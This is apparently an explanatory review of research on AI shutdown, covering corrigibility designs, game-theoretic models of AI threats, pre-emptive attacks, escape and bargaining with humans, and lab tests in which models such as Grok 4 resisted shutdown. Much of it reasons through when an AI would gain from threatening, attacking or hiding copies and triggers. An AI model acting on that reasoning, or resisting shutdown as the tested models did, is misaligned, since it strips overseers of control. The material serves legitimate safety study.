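An agent avoids these conclusions only if it violates one of the conditions, so Thornley treats each condition as a place to look for a solution. One condition is that the agent cares only about the outcomes of its actions, and not about whether it tampered with the button to reach them. Thorstad thinks many agents would violate this condition. His dog would prefer to eat something it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent that respects human wishes may likewise prefer to continue, yet stop when asked.

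In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley accepts that an aversion to resisting shutdown would be good to train, but doubts that training would instill it reliably, because what counts as resistance depends on complex human preferences. For example, an agent resists if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids one by satisfying the user.

### No preference between longer and shorter lives

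Thornley's proposal drops a different condition, that the agent can rank any two outcomes. He calls the agent's whole sequence of situations and actions, roughly its life, a *trajectory*. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this rule "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

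This lack of preference differs from indifference, because a small improvement to one option does not create a preference for it. Thornley illustrates the idea with ice cream. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. A large enough change would give that person a preference between pistachio and mint, but no change should give the agent a preference between runs of different lengths. The scheduling agent would prefer a good ten-day run to a bad one, and a good twenty-day run to a bad one, but it would have no preference between any ten-day run and any twenty-day run, however good or bad either was.

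Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down. It therefore won't give up anything to delay a shutdown. The proposal's main attraction is that this should hold even for an agent with a goal nobody intended, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Designers would not have to get the agent's other goals right to be able to stop it.

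Thornley takes lacking a preference to mean choosing at random. To train an agent to choose this way, he and his collaborators put it in the same small environment many times and reduce its reward when it keeps choosing lives of the same length. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is vary the length at random. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues used this method in simple grid worlds and trained agents that scored close to perfect on both of their measures, which were how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths and how well it performs given the length of its life.

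Thorstad objects that the second measure doesn't show how much less useful the training makes an agent. In his example, an agent collects coins on a small grid. The game lasts two steps, but reaching a button adds three more. An ordinary agent goes to the button and collects both coins. An agent trained by Cullen's method does this only about half the time. If the longer game offered 100 coins and the shorter one a single coin, the trained agent would average about 50 coins. It would still get a perfect score, because the measure compares each game only with the best game of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

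It is uncertain how much this would matter outside a grid world. If a software crash counts as a shutdown, the neutrality that keeps the scheduling agent from resisting its operators could also keep it from trying to prevent a crash. The company would then need other software to keep the agent running.

### Absolute priority for stop commands

One simple idea is to penalize an agent heavily for disobeying a stop command. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show why no fixed penalty is enough. Suppose the penalty is 100 points and each completed task is worth 10. An agent with one task left will obey, but an agent with eleven left will disobey because it can gain 110 points by carrying on. The penalty would have to grow with the number of tasks, which has no upper limit.

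An infinite penalty fails for another reason. Infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 10, so an obedient agent could no longer tell good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues propose two separate scores, compared in *lexicographic* order, the way a dictionary orders words. The agent first compares its options on whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and compares them on the task only if they tie. No amount of task value can then outweigh disobedience, and the agent can still choose sensibly among obedient actions.

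Benavoli and colleagues warn that a system may not learn this rule from examples of human choices. If the examples do not record whether the human had ordered a shutdown, the system learns only which choice people made more often and applies it in every situation. They suggest building in the first score and training only the second. That is straightforward in a mathematical model, but today's large language models acquire their behavior through training and have no separate place for such a score.

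Absolute rules are also hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Any car journey carries some risk of killing someone, so a strict rule against killing would forbid driving. Benavoli and colleagues think a stop command avoids much of this problem because it is comparatively clear what obeying means. The consequences of stopping must still be acceptable, so they require arrangements like those in aircraft, where a qualified pilot takes over when the autopilot disengages. If the grid company has no backup, an agent with this design will stop at once and let the blackout happen, because its rule forbids it to weigh the harm. Perez thinks the law should require limits on what an agent can do, and ways of stopping it that do not need its cooperation, because this design depends on outside arrangements.

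*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) develops a similar design, in which the agent puts obeying commands and leaving the chance of a successful shutdown unchanged ahead of its task. The paper also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so a system can respond to every human intervention and still produce bad results, or be beneficial without responding to human control at all.

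### A system whose goal is to shut down

Russell applied the coffee argument to "more or less any definite objective", and Conitzer stresses the words "more or less". The obvious exception is the objective of being off. In an early version of this idea, Jarryd Martin and co-authors (2016) gave an agent negative rewards at every moment until it entered a state it could never leave, where the reward was zero. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the result as fairly safe but not very useful, because the agent shuts itself down instead of working.

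Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose agents whose only final goal is shutdown. They see three advantages: developers might be able to train such agents by reinforcement learning, the agents would lack some of the dangerous instrumental incentives, and they would act as tripwires for dangerous abilities. An owner can get useful work from such an agent by offering to shut it down once it completes a task. Conitzer suggests instead giving the agent an ordinary task as a second objective, to pursue if it fails to achieve shutdown.

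The tripwire depends on how hard it is to reach the switch. Conitzer imagines two *sandboxes*, restricted computing environments, one inside the other. The inner one is deliberately weak, and just outside it is a simple button that shuts the system down. The outer one is as strong as possible. For example, if the designers fear that the system will gain unrestricted internet access, they create a public web page that shuts it down as soon as anyone visits, and tell the system about the page. If the system ever gains that access, visiting the page is the quickest way to its goal of being shut down, so it stops before doing anything else with the access.

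Conitzer lists four assumptions needed for this to guarantee safety. Reaching the button must take less ability than doing anything dangerous. Developers must test a system that can reach the button but is not yet dangerous before they build anything stronger. That system must press the button immediately, and people must then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". The last one looks doubtful, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a strong incentive to make the button harder to reach and try again.

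Another risk is that people might come to rely on the system for essential services while it spent years failing to find a way out. If it then succeeded, it would shut down as its designers had asked, and those services would fail. Conitzer therefore prefers escape routes that a system finds either at once or never.

The most serious worry about a system that wants to be shut down is that it could cause harm to get people to do it. People switch off AI systems that behave dangerously, so a system that cannot shut itself down may have a reason to behave dangerously. Soares and co-authors raised the milder possibility that it would manipulate people into shutting it down, a problem that Goldstein and Robinson argue their proposal can overcome. Any goal might give a system some reason to cause harm, but here the reason comes from people's own safety policy. If a company shuts down every agent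 that takes a power plant offline, an agent could get itself shut down by taking one offline.

Conitzer's design reduces this danger if pressing the button is always easier than causing harm. A reliable promise of shutdown in return for good work would also help, provided the system does not count a later restart as breaking the promise. If both fail, switching the system off rewards the attack and may teach later systems to attack, but leaving it on gives it a reason to do something worse.

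## When avoiding shutdown turns into retaliation

A preference to keep running does not by itself give an agent a reason to hurt anyone. The agent could move to another machine, argue against the shutdown, or obey. The retaliation claim also depends on its fifth condition, that harm or threats serve the system better than complying or moving elsewhere. Whether they do depends on the purpose of the harm, and people use "retaliation" to mean at least four different things.

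### Threats, pre-emption, arranged consequences and revenge

Suppose the grid company plans to shut down its scheduling agent at noon, and the agent learns of the plan at nine.

The agent might threaten to take power plants offline unless the company cancels the shutdown order. The agent does best if the company gives in, because it then keeps running without having to cause a blackout.

*Pre-emption* means striking first because one expects an attack. The agent causes a blackout at eleven without warning, so that the staff are too busy to shut it down. An agent could do this even if nobody had planned to shut it down.

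If an agent has *arranged in advance* for its shutdown to cause harm, the harm follows without any further decision by the agent. For example, the agent might leave something behind that takes plants offline once it stops. Such an arrangement may make the company hesitate to shut the agent down, but only if the company knows about it.

*Revenge* is harm that can no longer prevent anything. Suppose the company has closed both sites, and a forgotten copy elsewhere causes a blackout even though it gains nothing. The instrumental argument gives a system no reason to do this, so the system would have to value punishment for its own sake.

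Each calls for a different defense. If the company keeps its plan secret until noon, the agent can neither threaten nor pre-empt, but an arrangement it made a month earlier still takes effect. If the company has a firm policy of ignoring threats, the agent gains nothing by making them, but it may have more reason to attack without warning. Taking away the agent's means of doing harm works against all four if the company does it early enough.

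### Why a threat needs backing

If the company ignores the threat and ends every instance at noon, the agent can no longer cause a blackout and would gain nothing from one. A company that foresees this has little reason to give in. The threat is believable only if something that remains after the shutdown can and will carry it out.

Surviving copies could carry out the threat. They may also have a reason to, since a blackout after the company closes the eastern site might discourage it from closing the western one. But the blackout would reveal that copies had survived, so they might do better to stay quiet. A system that has already spread can therefore make the most believable threats, but it also has the least need to make them.

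An automatic trigger removes the decision, but it deters only people who know about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a Soviet machine will destroy the world after any nuclear attack, but the Soviet government has not yet announced it, so it deters no one. An agent that announced its trigger would tell the company's engineers what to look for. A network fault might also set off the trigger and cause the blackout while the agent was still running.

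A disposition to punish can make a threat believable even when there is nothing to gain from carrying it out. For example, people are often careful around someone known for holding grudges. Forethought's *Project Ideas* raises the possibility of AI systems that value frustrating others' preferences, and notes that human sadism is some precedent for such a trait arising naturally. However, even a vengeful system can't retaliate once it is switched off unless a copy survives or it has left a trigger in place.

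AI systems might be able to commit themselves in ways people cannot. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that a system could train itself further to follow a fixed policy, or hand its decisions to a successor built to follow one. The policy could be conditional, such as accepting no less than half and fighting if the other side refuses. But the model covers bargaining between two AI systems and assumes that each can prove its commitments to the other. If an agent proved to its own operators that it would punish them, they would have a strong reason to retrain it.

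The company can also commit itself, for example by making a rule that any threat leads to an immediate shutdown, with no discretion for the person on duty. If the agent learns of this rule before it commits to anything, it no longer has a reason to threaten. But if both sides bind themselves before they know what the other has done, neither can back down. DiGiovanni's model allows for this outcome, in which the two sides commit to incompatible demands and then carry out whatever they had committed to do in that case, which may be to fight.

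A threat can also work as a bluff, because the company may not know whether copies of the system or triggers for retaliation exist. Some threats are also easy to carry out. In laboratory tests, models have threatened to reveal an employee's secret, which takes a single message, whereas taking power plants offline requires much more.

### Comply, evade, threaten or attack

Suppose a system values continuing at 100 and stopping at 0, and cares about nothing else. Each option's value then equals the percentage chance that it keeps the system running. The chances below are invented.

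| Option | Loosely contained | Tightly contained | Tightly contained and unable to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evade by moving elsewhere | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Threaten | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Attack | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The loosely contained system's best option is to escape. If the company improves its security so that escape works only 5 percent of the time, threatening becomes the best option. Better containment has therefore made a threat more likely, although the system's goals haven't changed. This is a better reason to limit both what the system can damage and where it can go than to leave an escape route open, since an escaped system can do harm later and may be much harder to stop. With both limits in place, as in the last column, the system's best option is an escape attempt that fails 19 times out of 20.

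A system could also try to escape first and threaten only if that fails. This gives the tightly contained system a 33.5 percent chance of continuing to run (5 + 0.95 × 30), compared with 30 percent if it threatens at once. But a failed escape may put the company on its guard. If that cuts the threat's chance of success to 20 percent, the total falls to 24 percent and the system would do better to threaten immediately.

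Complying is worth 0 in this table, so any chance of continuing is better. That changes if the agent expects to gain something by complying. Suppose the company plans to repair and restart the agent, and the agent values this at 35. The tightly contained agent now complies instead of threatening, though the loosely contained one still evades. An aversion to harming people has a similar effect. If the agent counts threatening people as a loss of 40, the threat is worth −10, which is less than complying.

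### How much an agent would pay to be safe from shutdown

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when attacking would benefit an agent that people might shut down at any time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities. The agent earns 1 unit of reward in each time step. It values each step's reward at a fraction *γ* of the previous step's, so a *γ* close to 1 means a patient agent. In each step, people shut it down for good with probability *p*.

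If the agent never confronts people, its expected value is 1 / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)). If it confronts them immediately, it loses *C* once and receives no reward in that step, but then runs forever, for a total value of *γ* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*. The agent does better by confronting them if the second value is larger.

| Patience (*γ*) | Chance of shutdown per step (*p*) | Value of never confronting | Value of confronting, before its cost | Confront if the cost is below |
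|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | never worthwhile |

The patient agent would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1 percent risk. The short-sighted agent cares too little about the future to give up even one step's reward, so it would not fight even if it lost nothing else by fighting.

Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, and the result depends heavily on this. Suppose instead that an attack carries no direct penalty but succeeds only with probability *s*, and that failure leaves the agent switched off. The patient agent's attack is then worth 99*s*, which exceeds 50.25 only if *s* is above about 51 percent. An agent facing a small constant risk of shutdown would therefore need better than even odds of success to gain from attacking.

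Suppose the agent learns that it will certainly be off after this step. Not confronting is worth only 1, so attacking is the better choice even if its chance of success is just over 1 percent. A routine risk of shutdown gives even a patient agent little reason to attempt an attack that will probably fail, but learning that shutdown is certain can make the attempt worthwhile. Saklakov also notes that an agent expecting an imminent attack would have more reason to confront people, though his model keeps the risk fixed.

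He concludes that a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with what people want, would almost always have a reason to confront them. That conclusion depends on Turner's theorem about how many goals favor staying on, so the objections to counting goals apply to it too. The formulas, which don't depend on the theorem, show what an agent with a given level of patience would do if it cared only about its own reward.

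Saklakov's agent must either confront people or stay under their control. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, adds a third option, which is to leave Earth. A capable system could cooperate with people while it built an industrial base in space, and become harder to shut down as it depended less on Earth. Fighting people in the meantime could cut it off from factories and components it still needed. This is consistent with the table above, where a good chance of evasion makes threats less attractive. But Potapov expects such a project to take decades to a century, so it wouldn't help an agent facing imminent shutdown. Independence would also leave the system with less to lose in a later fight.

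### Why the two sides might fail to bargain

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some agreement that even enemies would both prefer to a fight. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states nevertheless go to war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's answer to AI systems whose power is roughly human-level and whose goals conflict with ours.

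In Fearon's *bargaining model*, two sides dispute something worth 1. If each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of what they are disputing, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Both therefore prefer any division that gives each more than 0.4. Under such a division, a scheduling agent might stop controlling the plants but continue to advise the dispatchers.

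Agreement can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting. Together they want at least 1.12, but there is only 1 to divide.

Goldstein thinks such *information failures* are especially likely between people and AI systems. People cannot work out a system's chance of winning a conflict from its benchmark scores. Nobody has fought such a conflict before, and people cannot easily predict how a trained system will behave in unfamiliar situations. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools, and so put their own chance of winning at 100 percent. Each side can also gain by bluffing, and a bluff works better when the other side has little to check it against.

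Honesty would be of limited help, because each side could use what the other revealed. An agent could prove its strength by explaining exactly how it would resist a shutdown, but the company would then fix the weaknesses this revealed. If the company showed the agent every detail of its shutdown plan, the agent could use that information to resist it.

### When one side is growing stronger

Two sides that agree about everything can still fight if one will later have reason to break a deal and nothing can make it comply. This is a *commitment problem*. Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power over time, so that people could not trust them to keep terms they accepted while they were weak.

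Suppose people and an AI system divide a stake worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes both stakes. For people, fighting then means trying to shut the system down while they probably still can, since the system's chance of winning is 0.3 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. Fighting in either period reduces each side's total by 0.1.

| | People | AI system | Total |
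|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 | 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Peace, at its best for people | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 2.0 |

In the second period the system could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it will accept nothing less, which leaves people at most 0.2. Even if the system gives them the whole first stake, peace is worth only 1.2 to them. War is worth 1.3, so they strike now.

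Both sides lose by this, because each would be better off than in a war if people received 1.4 over the two periods and the system received 0.6. But the system would have to settle for 0.6 in the second period when it could fight for 0.8, and no promise it makes today can prevent it from changing its mind.

A system that foresees an attack by people has a reason to strike first. Waiting for the attack is worth 0.5 to it, but if surprise raised its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.4, striking first would be worth 0.7. This can happen even if neither side is hostile or mistaken.

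Whether peace is possible depends on the size of the power shift. If the system's later chance of winning were 0.8 instead of 0.9, people could get at most 1.3 from peace, the same as from war. Below 0.8, a peaceful agreement is possible. Goldstein therefore recommends capping improvements in AI capabilities. He also cites later work by Fearon, which found that rational opponents may be able to bargain through a gradual shift in power, so sudden jumps in ability are more dangerous.

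The off switch is hard to bargain over because a working switch changes who would win the next dispute. Goldstein compares it to the Golan Heights, high ground that gave whoever held it a decisive military advantage. In the example above, a reliable switch might reduce the system's later chance of winning from 0.9 to almost nothing. People would then have no need to strike now, but the system would have given up the power it needed to enforce the rest of the deal.

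Goldstein also thinks a fight would be hard to keep small once it began. Human wars sometimes stay small because both sides recognize the same limit, such as a coastline or a ban on certain weapons. An AI system may have no territory or civilians for its opponent to spare. When the grid company closes one data center, its agent may have no way to tell whether the company intends to stop there.

The argument so far treats humanity as a single player that attacks as soon as it would gain by doing so. In practice, competing companies and governments make the decisions about AI systems. Many of them benefit from a more capable system and would bear only part of the harm if it later became dangerous. They may be slower to attack than the model predicts, which gives the system less reason to strike first but leaves people weaker if a conflict comes later. The AI side might not be united either,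 but Goldstein replies that it would not need a government, since loosely coordinated systems could fight something more like a guerrilla war.

### Promises to a system that is off

The grid company has a commitment problem too. Suppose it promises to repair its agent and restart it within a week if the agent shuts down quietly. Once the agent is off, it cannot enforce that promise by complaining, refusing to work or taking the company to court. The company may have been sincere, but it may find a cheaper agent during the week and decide not to restart the old one.

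The agent's estimate of that risk affects what it does at noon. If it values a restart at 100 but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the company will keep its promise, complying is worth 20, so a threat with a 30 percent chance of working is better. If it thinks the chance is 60 percent, complying is worth 60, which is better than trying to escape, even for a loosely contained agent. A reputation for keeping promises to AI systems could therefore make switching them off less dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve the weights, which would keep a restart possible, but it would not require anyone to restart the agent.

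*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, centers on mutual distrust between people and misaligned AI systems. It considers systems that can reason strategically and are powerful enough to matter but can still be stopped. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Attacks by people include shutting the system down, retraining it, or taking complete control of it, while an attack by the system means permanently disempowering people.

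| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for it either way, and the same is true for people. So both attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

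Salib and Goldstein invented the numbers and acknowledge that some of their results depend on them. If an AI could gain only 2,500 from a one-sided attack because it relied on people to run its power plants and data centers, it would do better to ignore people who ignored it. If people also gained only 2,500 from a one-sided attack, peace would be stable as long as each side expected it, though mutual fear could still lead both to attack.

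### Contract and property rights

Threatening to punish an AI system for attacking does not solve the dilemma. Salib and Goldstein point out that the system already expects people to switch it off if they can, and that the law can do nothing worse to it.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that an AI would believe in the obvious alternative, a legal right not to be switched off. Each protection burdens people, who could withdraw it once the system had relaxed its defences. The right also works only for some payoffs. Salib and Goldstein suppose that it leads the AI to obey people and work for them, which gives the AI a payoff of 1,500 and people 3,500. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer this to attacking, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer it to leaving the AI alone, so the two must have more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack gained 3,999 instead of 5,000, no right of this kind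 could keep the peace.

People and AI systems could not simply sign a peace contract either. If one side broke it by destroying the other, the destroyed side could not sue, and there might be no court to hear the case.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. For example, an AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, a deal small enough for a court to enforce. In their model, each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking. Trade can also continue after that, while an attack ends it.

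This calculation gives a trade in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more trades. That holds only for very patient systems. If a system values each trade at *γ* times the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − *γ*). For Saklakov's patient agent, whose *γ* is 0.99, that is 300, so no number of equal trades would outweigh 5,000. The system would need a *γ* above 0.9994, or gains from trade that grew over time.

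A risk of shutdown lowers the value of future trades, as impatience does, because shutdown would end the series early. Even a perfectly patient system would value the trades at only 300 if there were a 1 percent chance before each new trade that people would switch it off. Trade gives the system a reason to keep the peace only if it expects to keep running, which is hard to assure when the dispute is about whether people may switch it off.

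Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between them, and in an experiment, Israelis given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that trade discourages violence, but the people studied needed each other as neighbors and customers, and an AI system's need for human labor might not last. Salib and Goldstein argue that it could last much longer than many expect, even after AI systems surpass people at most tasks.

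Rights could also strengthen the system. Money buys computing power, and an AI that owns both may be harder to stop. In the two-period example, peace was worth 0.1 less to people than war, so trade worth 0.1 to them would have closed the gap. But if the same trade raised the system's later chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.95, it would have to be worth 0.15 to people to close the gap. Rights therefore make peace more likely only if they add to people's gains faster than to the system's power.

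### Paying an AI system to cooperate

Other researchers propose deals with individual AI systems instead of general rights. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is about systems that secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. The developer will soon replace such a system, possibly with one that doesn't share its goals, so the system might accept payment for admitting that it is misaligned, reporting security flaws, or ending its sabotage of safety research.

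An AI cannot legally sign a contract, so Redwood Research suggests that developers pay into a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people developed better tools for checking whether the system had kept its side of the deal. The system would have to trust the trustees more than the company that wanted to switch it off.

The system also has to believe that the offer is real. Developers routinely test models in fictional situations and can train false beliefs into them, and a fake offer would be a good way to get a misaligned system to confess. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests that a system doing AI research inside a company might know enough about these techniques to judge how hard a given piece of evidence would be to fake. Even if the offer were real, the system could still lose the money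 later, since it could not easily defend its property. The taxonomy therefore favors deals that both sides can complete soon, with irreversible payments that the system can verify.

A company may also no longer exist, or may have lost its influence, by the time its long-term promises fall due. According to a comment on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, promises a company cannot guarantee might damage the credibility of human promises in general.

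A deal to accept disconnection is unusually one-sided. The company can see within minutes that the known instances have stopped, although it can't rule out hidden copies. The system, meanwhile, has to wait for its reward while it is off. Paying in advance moves the risk to the company, because the system could take the payment and resist anyway. Both sides could reduce their risk by proceeding in stages. The company might pay part of the money for each site the system hands over, so neither could gain much by cheating at any one stage.

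There is little experimental evidence on whether payments change what AI systems do. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a test by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters, and in some versions offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But the money had no more effect than the chance to take its objection directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The model may have responded to having someone to complain to. The test did not involve an attempt to shut the model down.

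Such a deal with one instance of a model may also not bind another instance that has no record of it. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the agreement so that every instance knows of it. Payment might even encourage bad behavior. Transformer points out that a system offered $5,000 for each proof of its past scheming could scheme in order to sell the proof.

### Systems that would not bargain

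A deal has to offer the system more than it could expect to get by fighting, so the share it must be offered grows as the system gets stronger. Suppose it had a 99 percent chance of winning everything at stake, and fighting would lose it the equivalent of only 0.1 percent of that. It would reject any offer below 98.9 percent, which would leave people about 1 percent. Goldstein excludes AI systems far stronger than humanity from his analysis, comparing them to people stepping on anthills. Redwood Research likewise expects a system that could take over and always wants more to ignore any offer.

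Deals may therefore be useful only for a limited time. The taxonomy describes a case of fast progress in which one generation of systems is so well controlled that deals are unnecessary, and the next is so powerful that no realistic offer would satisfy it. Slower progress would leave more time between these stages. Some systems might also remain easy to satisfy at any level of ability, because they want something people can readily provide or gain little from having more.

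An aligned system also falls outside these models, because it has nothing to gain from defeating the people it is trying to help. It would accept a shutdown without needing anything in return. Saklakov represents such a system by making its cost of confrontation effectively infinite, which guarantees that it never attacks. People who could not tell that it was safe might still switch it off and lose its services, but it would not fight back.

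A real system's aversion to harming people may be strong but finite. Suppose Saklakov's patient agent assigns confrontation a cost of 60. With a 1 percent risk of shutdown in each step, it would attack only if that cost were below 48.75, so it does not attack. If it learns that people will certainly shut it down after the current step, the limit rises to 98 and the same agent attacks. Its values have not changed, and years of good behavior under a low risk of shutdown would not have revealed the danger. To find out how such an agent responds to a shutdown, researchers have to test it when it believes one is coming.

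## How models behave in shutdown tests

Researchers have run shutdown tests since 2024, usually by giving a model a task and letting it find out that someone is about to switch it off. The scenarios are invented, and no real people can be harmed. People mostly accept the results but disagree about why the models act as they do and whether they would act the same way in real use.

### Palisade's experiments

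The largest set of tests comes from Palisade Research, which also ran the self-replication experiments. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of simple math problems and run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model was told that its next request would trigger a shutdown. It could make the request and leave its task unfinished, or it could interfere with the shutdown. A run counted as resistance if the model went on to answer later problems.

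According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. He doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and gave them no reason to see the shutdown as more than an interruption. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when the researchers told it to allow shutdown even at the expense of its task. Its rate dropped to 2 percent when they added that this took priority over any other instruction.

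The instruction worked less well in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user's message. This surprised the researchers, and it matters because a company would normally put a rule about shutdown there. Landymore, in *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a “Survival Drive”*, reports that with an explicit instruction not to interfere, Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 97 percent of runs, up from 93 percent without it, and o3 resisted in 23 percent. These rates are much higher than Thorstad's, probably because they come from trials that used the system prompt.

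Palisade also told some models that they would never run again after the shutdown. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this modestly raised resistance in models that already resisted. Palisade's researchers suspected that the dramatic wording led models to treat the situation as fiction. But Landymore reports that models also resisted when the researchers made clear that only the computer environment would shut down.

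Thorstad warns against reading too much into one study of one harmless task. He also points out that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and that the behavior of the other twelve models might even be evidence against widespread resistance.

### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

A model told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown has to guess which instruction takes priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind argued that this ambiguity explained the resistance to shutdown better than a drive to survive. The paper describes a similar test, with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro in each condition. Its measure was stricter than Palisade's because the model counted as compliant only if it immediately requested the next problem.

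| Instructions about shutdown | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Put shutdown before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| None, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini also complied fully when given the clear wording. In a one-week project published by BlueDot Impact, a participant repeated the comparison on o4-mini, with 100 runs for each wording. The model resisted in about 15 percent of runs with Palisade's wording and in none with Google DeepMind's. When a model never resists in 100 runs, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 3 percent, or about 0.3 percent if it never resists in 1,000.

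Palisade's attempts at clearer wording did not always eliminate resistance, and Google DeepMind also found some when it tried that wording in its version of the test. Its researchers concluded that models are so sensitive to wording that researchers can learn little about self-preservation from this test. They saw a risk of accidents, where neither the user nor the model intends harm, but no strong evidence that models pursue their own aims.

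The full compliance after a finished task fits this explanation, but it is also consistent with the instrumental argument, because an agent with nothing left to do loses nothing by stopping. The result is therefore evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake, but not against models avoiding shutdown to finish their work. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the models may well have recognized that avoiding shutdown was useful but given more weight to an explicit instruction. Developers cannot write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut. Another participant replied that reasoning about the immediate task was enough to explain the results, so they were not evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation.

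Later trials suggest that it can also be unclear who is giving the order. *ShutdownMod* inserted stop requests into software tasks already under way and collected 63,000 responses from seven models released in 2026. In the main trials, the models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. A smaller set of trials had no signatures. The table shows the share of responses that did not comply on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

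| Model | With a signature to check | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

A model is sometimes right to ignore a stop request it cannot verify, because an outsider may have written it. When the researchers planted a stop request in files that the models read while working, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. An outsider could therefore halt Gemini by hiding a sentence in a file. Qwen's operator, however, would have trouble halting it without a signature.

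The models did not always stop after confirming the signature. In tests built from real developers' sessions, 61 percent of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these look like mistakes. In 18.5 percent of the failures whose reasons the researchers classified, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In others, the model put its task first. Kimi K3 received an order to stop and a warning that it had nearly used up its budget, and took this as a reason to finish quickly.

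These results support part of the ambiguity explanation. Clear priorities and a verifiable order remove most of the failures, but a few remain in models that identify the order as genuine. *ShutdownMod* also measures a milder form of resistance than Palisade's test did. Its models could ignore a shutdown request but had no shutdown mechanism to interfere with, and the test would miss a model that persuaded its operator never to request shutdown.

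### Blackmail in a fictional company

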